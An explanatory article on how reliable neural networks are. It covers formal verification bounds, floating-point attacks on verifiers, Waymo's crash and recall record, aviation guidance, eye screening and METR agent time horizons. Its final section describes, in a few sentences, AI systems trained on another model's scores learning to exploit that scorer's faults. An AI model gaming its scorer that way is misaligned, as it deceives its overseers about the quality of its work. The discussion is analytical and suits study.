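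Repeatedly retraining a network on its failures will probably make it more reliable, but each new version has been tested less than the one it replaces. The old test results are still some evidence of the new version's reliability if the two versions are similar. It is hard to judge how strong that evidence is, because two networks that differ only in their random seed can have very different rare failures, as Price and colleagues found with long carries.

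A new environment causes the same problem even if the network is unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that in 1993 nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from tests at another.

### Bounds instead of samples

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines verification as checking whether a property holds for a network, with a guarantee for the result. Verification tries to do this without sampling. The property is often that the network's answer for a given image stays the same when any or all of the pixels change by up to a set limit. A proof covers every permitted change, including those nobody has thought of, whereas an attack that finds no error may have missed one that a better attack would find.

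The simplest method is interval bound propagation. The program starts with the lowest and highest brightness that each pixel can take, then calculates the lowest and highest possible output of every unit, layer by layer.

Take a network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The network computes the score h₁ + h₂ − 1 and classifies the image as "7" if the score is positive and "1" if it is negative. For an image with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, the units output 0.6 and 1.0, so the score is 0.6 and the network classifies the image as "7". The table shows what happens when each pixel may change by up to 0.1 or 0.2.

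| Quantity | Original image | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| h₂ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Score | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.4 |

A few additions and subtractions show that changes of up to 0.1 can't lower the score below 0.2, so the answer is certain to stay "7" for all of the infinitely many images those changes could produce.

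With changes of up to 0.2, the calculated range includes negative scores, so the method can't prove that the answer is safe, even though it is. The lowest value of h₁ requires x₂ to be 0.4, and the lowest value of h₂ requires it to be 0. No image can have both, but the interval method combines the two lowest values because it calculates each unit's range separately. For changes of this size, both weighted sums are always positive, so the score equals 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.2.

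An exact verifier tracks such connections. When a unit's weighted sum could be positive or negative, the verifier checks the two cases separately. Each such unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers use bounds to rule out most of these, but Huang and colleagues note that even simple properties can be computationally very hard to check.

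### Certified accuracy on MNIST

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which it is proved that no alteration up to a stated size can change the answer. It is a lower limit on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack. Accuracy under a known attack, such as the 89.3% of Mądry and colleagues' network, is only an upper limit.

Interval bounds are usually far too wide for an ordinary network, but developers can train a network to keep them narrow. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports that a network trained this way reached a certified accuracy of about 92% on MNIST when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. By 2023, other researchers had reached between 93% and 94% for changes of the same size, and about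 98% for changes of up to 0.1.

At the larger limit, more than 600 of the 10,000 test digits still have no proof. Some of them may be safe anyway, as in the two-pixel example. The networks with the best certified accuracy at that limit also misread about 120 unaltered digits, nearly four times as many as one of An and colleagues' ordinary networks. An engineer who expects no hostile changes would therefore get more errors by choosing one of these certified networks over that ordinary one.

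Verifiers can now work on much larger networks than in 2018, when Huang and colleagues wrote that verifiers either handled only small networks or gave approximate guarantees. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers, has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but some of the tasks on it allow only a few input values to change. More generally, Bensalem and colleagues write that verification methods limit either the number of units in the network or the number of inputs that may vary. They doubt that such methods will scale to modern networks with billions of units and argue for statistical guarantees instead, but these again raise the problem of collecting enough tests.

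### Digits outside the proof

A certified accuracy of 93% on 10,000 test images means that the network classifies 93% of them correctly and that a verifier has proved small changes to those images won't alter its answers. An engineer can also run the verifier on a new digit to prove that small changes won't alter the network's answer, but this doesn't show whether the answer is right. The share of future digits that the network will read correctly and stably can still only be estimated from a sample, with the same limits as any other test result.

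The permitted changes are also a small part of what can happen to a digit. Moving a digit one pixel to the left can turn some pixels from white to black, a change of 1.0 that far exceeds the limit of 0.3, though a person would hardly notice the shift. Researchers can write separate proofs for shifts and rotations, but they have to think of each kind of change first.

Raising the limit to cover more changes creates a different problem, because some of those changes can alter the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits within the usual limits until people saw a different digit. Networks trained to resist changes often kept the original answer, which was now wrong. If a permitted change can turn a 3 into a 5, a network proven to keep the same answer under every permitted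 change must misclassify at least one of the two images.

Even within its limits, a proof may not hold for the program that actually runs, because theorems are proved about exact numbers and computers round. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 from that result gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. A graphics chip may add the same numbers in a different order from the verifier and get a slightly different score.

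Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point rounding error to defeat an exact verifier in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier could only just certify them, then found changes within the certified limits that made the network misclassify the images. A verifier can allow for its own rounding, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this isn't enough, because the deployed network may round differently. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this attack.

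Those networks were designed to exploit rounding. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes a score by a tiny amount, so it matters only for images that the verifier could barely certify. An engineer can exclude those images by requiring a small safety margin. The margin won't protect against a network designed to exploit rounding, so a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier has more reason to worry.

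In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised the more general problem that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. For a cheque reader, the description would have to include the scanner and the program that cuts the writing into digits. If that program cuts a 10 in the wrong place, a proof about the network's answers to single digits doesn't rule out a misread amount.

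### A controller with five inputs

Proof works better when a network has few inputs and engineers can say exactly what it should do. The best-known example is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It recommends either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

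The designers had calculated the advice for a grid of situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. Unlike MNIST, this task therefore has a specification, the table, that doesn't depend on how people write or read digits.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of these networks, each of which has 300 ReLU units. They proved, for example, that a network never advises that no turn is needed when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. Such a proof covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds within stated ranges, rather than small changes to a few known examples. The researchers also found situations in which a network violated a property they had expected to hold.

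In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), Jia and Rinard later proposed an even simpler approach, which is to round each input to one of a limited number of values before it reaches the network, then check every possible combination. Five inputs with 100 values each have 10 billion combinations, which a computer testing a million a second would finish in less than three hours. If the computer runs the same program on the same kind of chip as the aircraft, the results include the effects of rounding in the network's arithmetic. Checking every combination is infeasible for MNIST, where even two brightness values per pixel would give 2^784 images.

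A complete check of the ACAS Xu networks covers only the advice they give for each set of five input numbers. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, a network may give the advice its designers specified for that input, and following it could still steer the aircraft towards a collision.

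## Safety-critical systems that contain neural networks

Most neural networks have more than five inputs. Engineers who put one of these larger networks into a car, an aircraft or a clinic usually can't prove that its answers are right, so they design the rest of the system to cope when it is wrong.

### How a robotaxi tolerates mistakes

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Neural networks identify what the cars' sensors pick up and help predict how other road users will move. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, Waymo classes its system as Level 4. A Level 4 car does all the driving itself, but only in restricted areas or conditions, and it must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails.

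Restricting the operating area keeps many unfamiliar inputs away from the networks. The cities in Waymo's crash statistics get very little snow, for example, so errors on snow-covered roads hardly matter there. A company can also tighten restrictions faster than it can repair software. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed but did not stop at a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company changed its weather and map restrictions the same day.

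A restriction works only if the car can tell where the permitted area ends. A map is enough to keep cars off all freeways, but a construction zone can appear overnight, and the car may have to recognise the cones itself. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because they could enter closed freeway construction zones, and it suspended freeway driving. After freeway driving resumed, cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo then narrowed the operating area, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Two days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports.

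Overlapping sensors protect against a different kind of error. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Darkness affects a camera much more than a lidar, so the lidar can detect an obstacle that the camera misses. Lohn points out that when a system ignores an unreliable camera, it relies on fewer components, so the benefit is limited by how often this happens and how independent the sensors are. Sensors also overlap less when the car has to interpret what it detects. Radar can help confirm that a large vehicle is ahead, but not that its red lights are flashing.

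A car also observes most objects many times. At ten images a second, a pedestrian in view for two seconds appears in 20 images. If a network misses pedestrians in 10% of images, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses the same person in all 20 is

0.1^20

which is effectively zero. But some people may be consistently hard to recognise. Suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 wears an unusual costume, and the network misses that person in 95% of images. The chance of missing such a person every time is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the network never detects about one pedestrian in 2,800. Its error rate per image has barely changed, from 10% to 10.1%. Repeated observation removes scattered errors but not persistent ones. It also takes time: at 30 mph, a car that waits for five more images travels almost 7 metres.

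The software must also retain what it has observed. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic. According to Tiền Phong, passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the software stopped following the stop signal. The car drove on and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction.

As a last resort, the car can stop. This is often safe on a city street, but it can block traffic, as happened when robotaxis shut down in San Francisco during a power cut. The software must also decide when to start again. At the flooded road and at the junction, the car reacted correctly at first and then drove on when it should not have.

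### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
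| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Waymo's researchers based the figures for human drivers on police records and mileage estimates from the same areas. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

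About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and the human average includes drunk and tired drivers. These results therefore support the claim that Waymo is safer than average human driving in those places, but not necessarily that it is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

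The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, separately analysed crashes from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 Waymo crashes.

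The reduction IIHS found was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and types of crash, and IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes overall. Both rely on mileage figures that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

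It isn't yet possible to tell from Waymo's mileage whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths separately. At the 2013 US average death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and anywhere from none to all three could have been fatal.

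Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies, and one death would raise it to about 435 million. The national average is also a poor comparison for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

Even so, the record is strong evidence that a system can be much safer than its components. At 25 mph, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours, so a crash with a serious injury or death happened roughly once every 3.6 million hours. A classifier that was 99.9% accurate and processed ten images a second would make about 130 million errors in those 3.6 million hours. Waymo does not publish the error rates of its networks, but those rates could be far worse than aviation standards allow and still be compatible with this record.

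### Failures around school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights are off. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to drive past these buses after stopping but before the lights were off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause.

Waymo's software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, so it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road. The company had tested the old feature and the new release, but evidently had not tested them together in enough situations of this kind.

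Waymo found the first known case on 22 September by monitoring its cars in use. It installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and later recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. By then, police or schools had issued 12 citations. NHTSA (2025) reported that the fleet drove two million miles a week, which gives a rate of roughly one citation per million miles. No collisions occurred, so the failure could not have shown up in crash statistics.

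Lohn notes that differences between human operators give some protection against a fault that affects all of them at once. A fleet of cars running the same software lacks that protection, but the company can correct every car in days if it has found the right cause.

The violations continued after Waymo's correction. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB found that five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. The human check failed in a situation that several human drivers also got wrong.

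In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA says most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has improved the cars' behaviour and received no citations since March. Both statements could be true if later changes fixed what the first correction did not.

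### What aviation regulators accept

Robotaxi companies find some faults in their systems after putting them into service. Aviation regulators want most of the evidence of safety before an aircraft flies, and they are still developing rules for learned components.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a concept paper, the second issue of which appeared in March 2024. The agency sorts applications by how much authority people keep. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works with a person as a team, and a Level 3 system acts with less human involvement or none. The 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels and excludes systems that continue to learn in service.

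EASA asks for learning assurance because ordinary development assurance doesn't suit neural networks. Developers must define the conditions in which the component will work, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the trained model on separate data. They must then check that the model still performs as expected on the aircraft's hardware. Where doubts remain, they can add a monitor or a conventional backup.

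The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for consultation. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025. Like EASA's guidance, it deals with models that developers train and then freeze, so the version in the aircraft is the one they tested.

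In a hypothetical landing system, a neural network locates the runway from camera images, and a conventional program compares the result with the aircraft's satellite position. If they disagree, the pilot breaks off the landing and tries again. If the network is badly wrong on one approach in 1,000 and the comparison misses one in 10,000 of those errors, a badly wrong position goes undetected on one approach in 10 million. This calculation assumes that the network and the comparison fail independently, and a wrong runway position in the map could make the comparison unreliable and mislead the pilot.

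EASA's approach allows unreliable components but limits what they may do. A network can advise a pilot or work with a monitor checking its output, if the whole function meets its target. Without such protection, a network would be very hard to approve for a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft, because testing can't show that it fails rarely enough. But these are rules and proposals, with no service record comparable to Waymo's.

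### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best if doctors find the damage early, so they advise people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects this damage without a specialist reading the retinal images.

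Staff at an ordinary clinic take two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the images are good enough, and another checks them for signs of disease. The system then refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. The FDA restricted its use to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. This restriction serves much the same purpose as a robotaxi's operating area.

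*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten US clinics and compared the system's results with those of an independent reading centre, which used more detailed images. The table covers the 819 people with results from both.

| Reading centre's finding | Referred by the system | Told to return in a year |
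|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 |
| No more than mild disease | 65 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. After adjusting for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited, the researchers reported 87.2% and 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial.

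The system made 90 errors in 819 results, an error rate of 11%. Most were unnecessary referrals, which led to an extra appointment for the patient. The 25 missed cases, about 3% of all results, were more serious. The system missed one in eight people with the disease, a higher failure rate than the one in ten uses that even the lowest level of IEC 61508 allows.

The system gave a result for 96.1% of the people whose eyes the reading centre could grade. When an image is too poor, the system prompts the operator to take another, and drops that widen the pupils can help. If the images are still too poor, the patient goes to a specialist. A new photograph can contain information that the first one lacked, so taking another is more useful than rereading the same image of a digit.

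The FDA could accept these error rates partly because screening without the system would probably miss more cases. The agency estimated that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. Even if doctors found every case among the other half, they would detect only about half of all cases. A system with 87.4% sensitivity would detect more if clinics used it on at least 58% of patients, although the patients it referred would still have to see a specialist.

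The disease also usually develops over years, so a second test may catch what the first one missed. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person twice would be about 1.6%. The true figure is probably higher because the network may miss the same unusual pattern again, although the disease tends to become easier to see as it worsens. A patient whose disease advances quickly, or who doesn't return, gets much less protection.

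### Time to correct an error

The three cases differ in how much time there is to correct an error and who could notice it.

| | Robotaxi | Aircraft, under EASA's guidance | Eye screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the network decides | Many times a second | From occasional advice to many times a second | Once per visit, usually a year apart |
| Time to correct an error | Often a few seconds or less | Seconds to minutes, depending on the function | Usually months |
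| Who or what checks in use | Other sensors and software, sometimes a remote worker | A pilot, a monitor or a backup system | A specialist for referrals, only the next test for people cleared |
| Who checks from outside | State permit authorities beforehand, NHTSA mainly after incidents | The regulator, before approval | The FDA, before sale |

Eye screening can tolerate the highest error rate per decision because it makes few decisions and usually leaves months to correct a mistake. Its most harmful errors also get the weakest check, since nobody routinely re-examines the people it clears. A robotaxi's neural network makes far more errors in a day, even if each decision is much more accurate, but the next image can correct many of them before the car has moved a metre.

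Sometimes there is no time for correction. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. NHTSA (2026), which is investigating, says Waymo reported minor injuries. Driving more slowly near the school might have prevented the collision, but a more accurate network might not have.

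## Whether classification errors predict accidents

A robotaxi or an eye-screening program can do its job even if its networks are sometimes wrong, so a network's error rate alone does not show how often people will get hurt. alyssavance's 2022 comparison of deep learning with human drivers put misread images and fatal crashes on the same scale. It also drew a conclusion about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue their designers' intended goals.

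### One fatal decision in ten billion

The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. alyssavance assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, which gives one fatal decision in 10 billion. A very good MNIST network misreads about one image in 1,000, so on that assumption human drivers are 10 million times as reliable. She puts the gap at a factor of about 100,000, which matches the 99.997% figure for Redwood Research's filter rather than the MNIST figure.

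She applies the same method to other activities. Three of her percentages have one nine too many, so all the percentages in the table are recalculated from her ratios.

| Activity | Her assumptions | One disaster in | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | One death per 100 million miles, 100 decisions a mile | 10 billion decisions | 99.99999999% |
| Serving at McDonald's | 70 million customers a day, about ten cases of racist abuse a year | 2.5 billion customers | 99.99999996% |
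| Commercial flying | 40 million flights a year, a handful of fatal crashes, 100 chances to crash per flight | 1 billion chances | 99.9999999% |
| Military shooting | 1 billion rounds and ten accidental deaths a year | 100 million rounds | 99.999999% |
| Cosmetic surgery | One death per 300,000 operations, 200 chances to kill per operation | 60 million chances | 99.999998% |
| Civilian shooting | 10 billion rounds and 500 accidental deaths a year | 20 million rounds | 99.999995% |

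She calls these rough estimates, but is confident that people would come out many orders of magnitude ahead however one did the calculation. For driving, that depends on the 100 decisions a mile, which is a guess. One commenter objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, and that another decision can easily correct most of the wrong ones. The objection is easier to assess with the terms written out:

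deaths per mile = decisions per mile × share that are critical × error rate × share of those errors that kill

The next table keeps the death rate and the 100 decisions a mile fixed. The last column gives the error rate that drivers would need to have at critical decisions.

| Decisions that are critical | Critical errors that kill | Drivers' error rate at critical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1 in 10 billion |
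| 1 in 1,000 | All | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If one decision in a thousand is critical, a driver faces a critical decision every ten miles, and the gap between drivers and MNIST networks shrinks from a factor of 10 million to 10,000. If drivers or their surroundings also keep all but one in 10,000 critical errors from causing a death, the gap disappears. These shares are illustrative, and the death rate alone isn't enough to determine which row is right.

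Estimated reliability also depends on which event is counted. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At 100 decisions a mile, that is one injury crash in about 27 million decisions, nearly 400 times the rate of deaths. Gwern raised a similar point about guns, which look very safe only if one leaves out suicides and homicides. alyssavance replied that intentional killing is more like misalignment than error.

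### How people avoid accidents

Ivan Vendrov replied to alyssavance that it was unfair to compare accuracy at classifying images with accuracy at avoiding catastrophe. He suspected that people are already worse than networks at classifying an image in under a second. The human reader in the 1992 Census competition got 1.57% of digits wrong, which supports him for digits. If misreading images led directly to accidents, people would be terrible drivers. Vendrov argued that people avoid accidents by acting cautiously in unfamiliar situations.

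Other commenters pointed out that errors can be corrected before they cause accidents. One recalled reading, without naming a source, that pilots make about one error every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it. At that rate, pilots would make 20 errors on a two-hour flight. alyssavance's figures imply roughly one fatal crash per 10 million flights, which would mean about 200 million errors per crash.

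The design of tools and surroundings also helps keep mistakes from causing accidents. Engineers have spent a century making car crashes less likely and less deadly. According to one commenter, people who tested joysticks in cars steered more precisely than with a wheel but crashed more, because it was easier to give an extreme input by accident. Surgery became much less deadly with better tools, training and procedures. There is also a selection effect, because a task that people did unreliably might not exist, or might exist in a more forgiving form.

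One reply was that the origin of human reliability doesn't matter, and that people should keep driving if they are safer than machines within the existing system of roads and procedures. This is a good argument about who should drive, but a weaker one about neural networks in general, because the same network could be safe on a road designed around its mistakes.

The comparison between a percentage of images and a percentage of decisions is therefore invalid, and Waymo's crash record supports that conclusion. But the rate of one death per 100 million miles doesn't depend on how anyone counts decisions. A machine that takes over driving has to match that rate, and a score on 10,000 images can't show that it does.

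### Errors over many steps

A system that can't correct its errors needs a far lower error rate. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is

(1 − p)^n

At 99.9% accuracy per step, a system completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. To complete 1,000 steps without an error 99% of the time, it needs an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps.

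If the system notices and repairs a share c of its errors, the chance becomes

(1 − p(1 − c))^n

Repairing nine in ten errors raises the success rate over 1,000 steps from 37% to 90%, and repairing 99 in 100 raises it to 99%. Each tenfold cut in unrepaired errors has the same effect as adding a nine to the accuracy of each step, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%.

Evidence about long tasks comes from AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through tasks in many steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it then fits a curve that predicts the success rate from the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts success half the time.

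Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for these curves, a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

0.5^(t/T)

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, that predicts 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 51 seconds and a 99.9% horizon of about 5 seconds. Horizons were doubling every seven months at the time, so Ord expected each further nine to take about two more years.

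Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, where a constant risk of failure would give 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but his squaring rule gives 0.4%.) People might be better at fixing mistakes, or the curve might fall slowly because it combines people of different ability.

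### Longer horizons and what they measure

METR has since measured much longer horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because the test has few very long tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

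Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that horizons at 80% success were between a quarter and a sixth as long as those at 50%. According to Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

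Extrapolating to 99% gives very different answers depending on the curve. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant risk after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution:

chance of success = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the risk per minute is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant risk implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while k = 0.6 implies 37 seconds. The type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

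A falling curve also can't show that agents become safer as they proceed. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half ten minutes, with a constant risk within each task. An agent would complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, the two-hour rate would be 47% squared, or 22%. The overall risk seems to fall because the agent fails nearly all of the hard tasks early and the easy ones remain.

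*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point and uses repeated runs of the same task to get around it. For five leading models in METR's original data, the repeated runs are evidence against a constant or falling risk, under assumptions that can't be checked with that data. With METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also can't tell whether the risk rises within a task or human time is just a loose measure of difficulty.

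There is good reason to doubt the measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, all six runs of a task would have agreed only 3% of the time. As with voting among networks on MNIST, rerunning the agent helps little on tasks it always fails.

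### Recovery from mistakes

Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 with 32 by a later model, and found the later model much more able to adapt to a mistake instead of repeating the same action. The paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and this ability to adapt, along with better reasoning and tool use. But agents still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information themselves. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may not notice anything wrong, unlike a driver who sees at once that the car has drifted out of lane.

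METR's tests mostly use tasks that a program can score, so they favour work with clear feedback. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended work, such as designing new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the agents' designs useful.

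Figures from real work are lower too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, the October rate for the longer tasks would have been only about 21%. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, far below METR's four hours. Part of that gap exists because METR measures task length by how long people new to a task take, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster.

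### From misread digits to AI alignment

alyssavance saw some reason for optimism in all this, because companies need better worst-case performance to sell their products. Her worry was that the same engineering could produce AI systems that seem safe, and almost always are, but fail catastrophically in conditions that nobody anticipated. A few very bad outcomes account for much of the risk from AI, so a low average error rate would be little comfort.

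In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR AI made the related argument that worst-case robustness might keep lagging behind average ability, as it had in KataGo and Redwood's filter. Making a classifier robust also tends to lower its accuracy on unaltered images. In 2022, the leading image classifier with certified robustness got 84% of unaltered ImageNet photographs right, while the best ordinary one got 91%.

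The lag matters for alignment because developers often train one AI system on scores from another, and this training also rewards answers that exploit the scorer's faults. FAR AI rated this risk as high when the scores come from a learned model. It rated the risk as lower when developers train a system to imitate people, because imitation gives the system little incentive to fool anyone. FAR AI worried less about faults in the main system, provided that system had good goals.

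FAR AI defined the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It subjectively estimated a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. FAR AI conceded that faults might disappear as systems became more capable.

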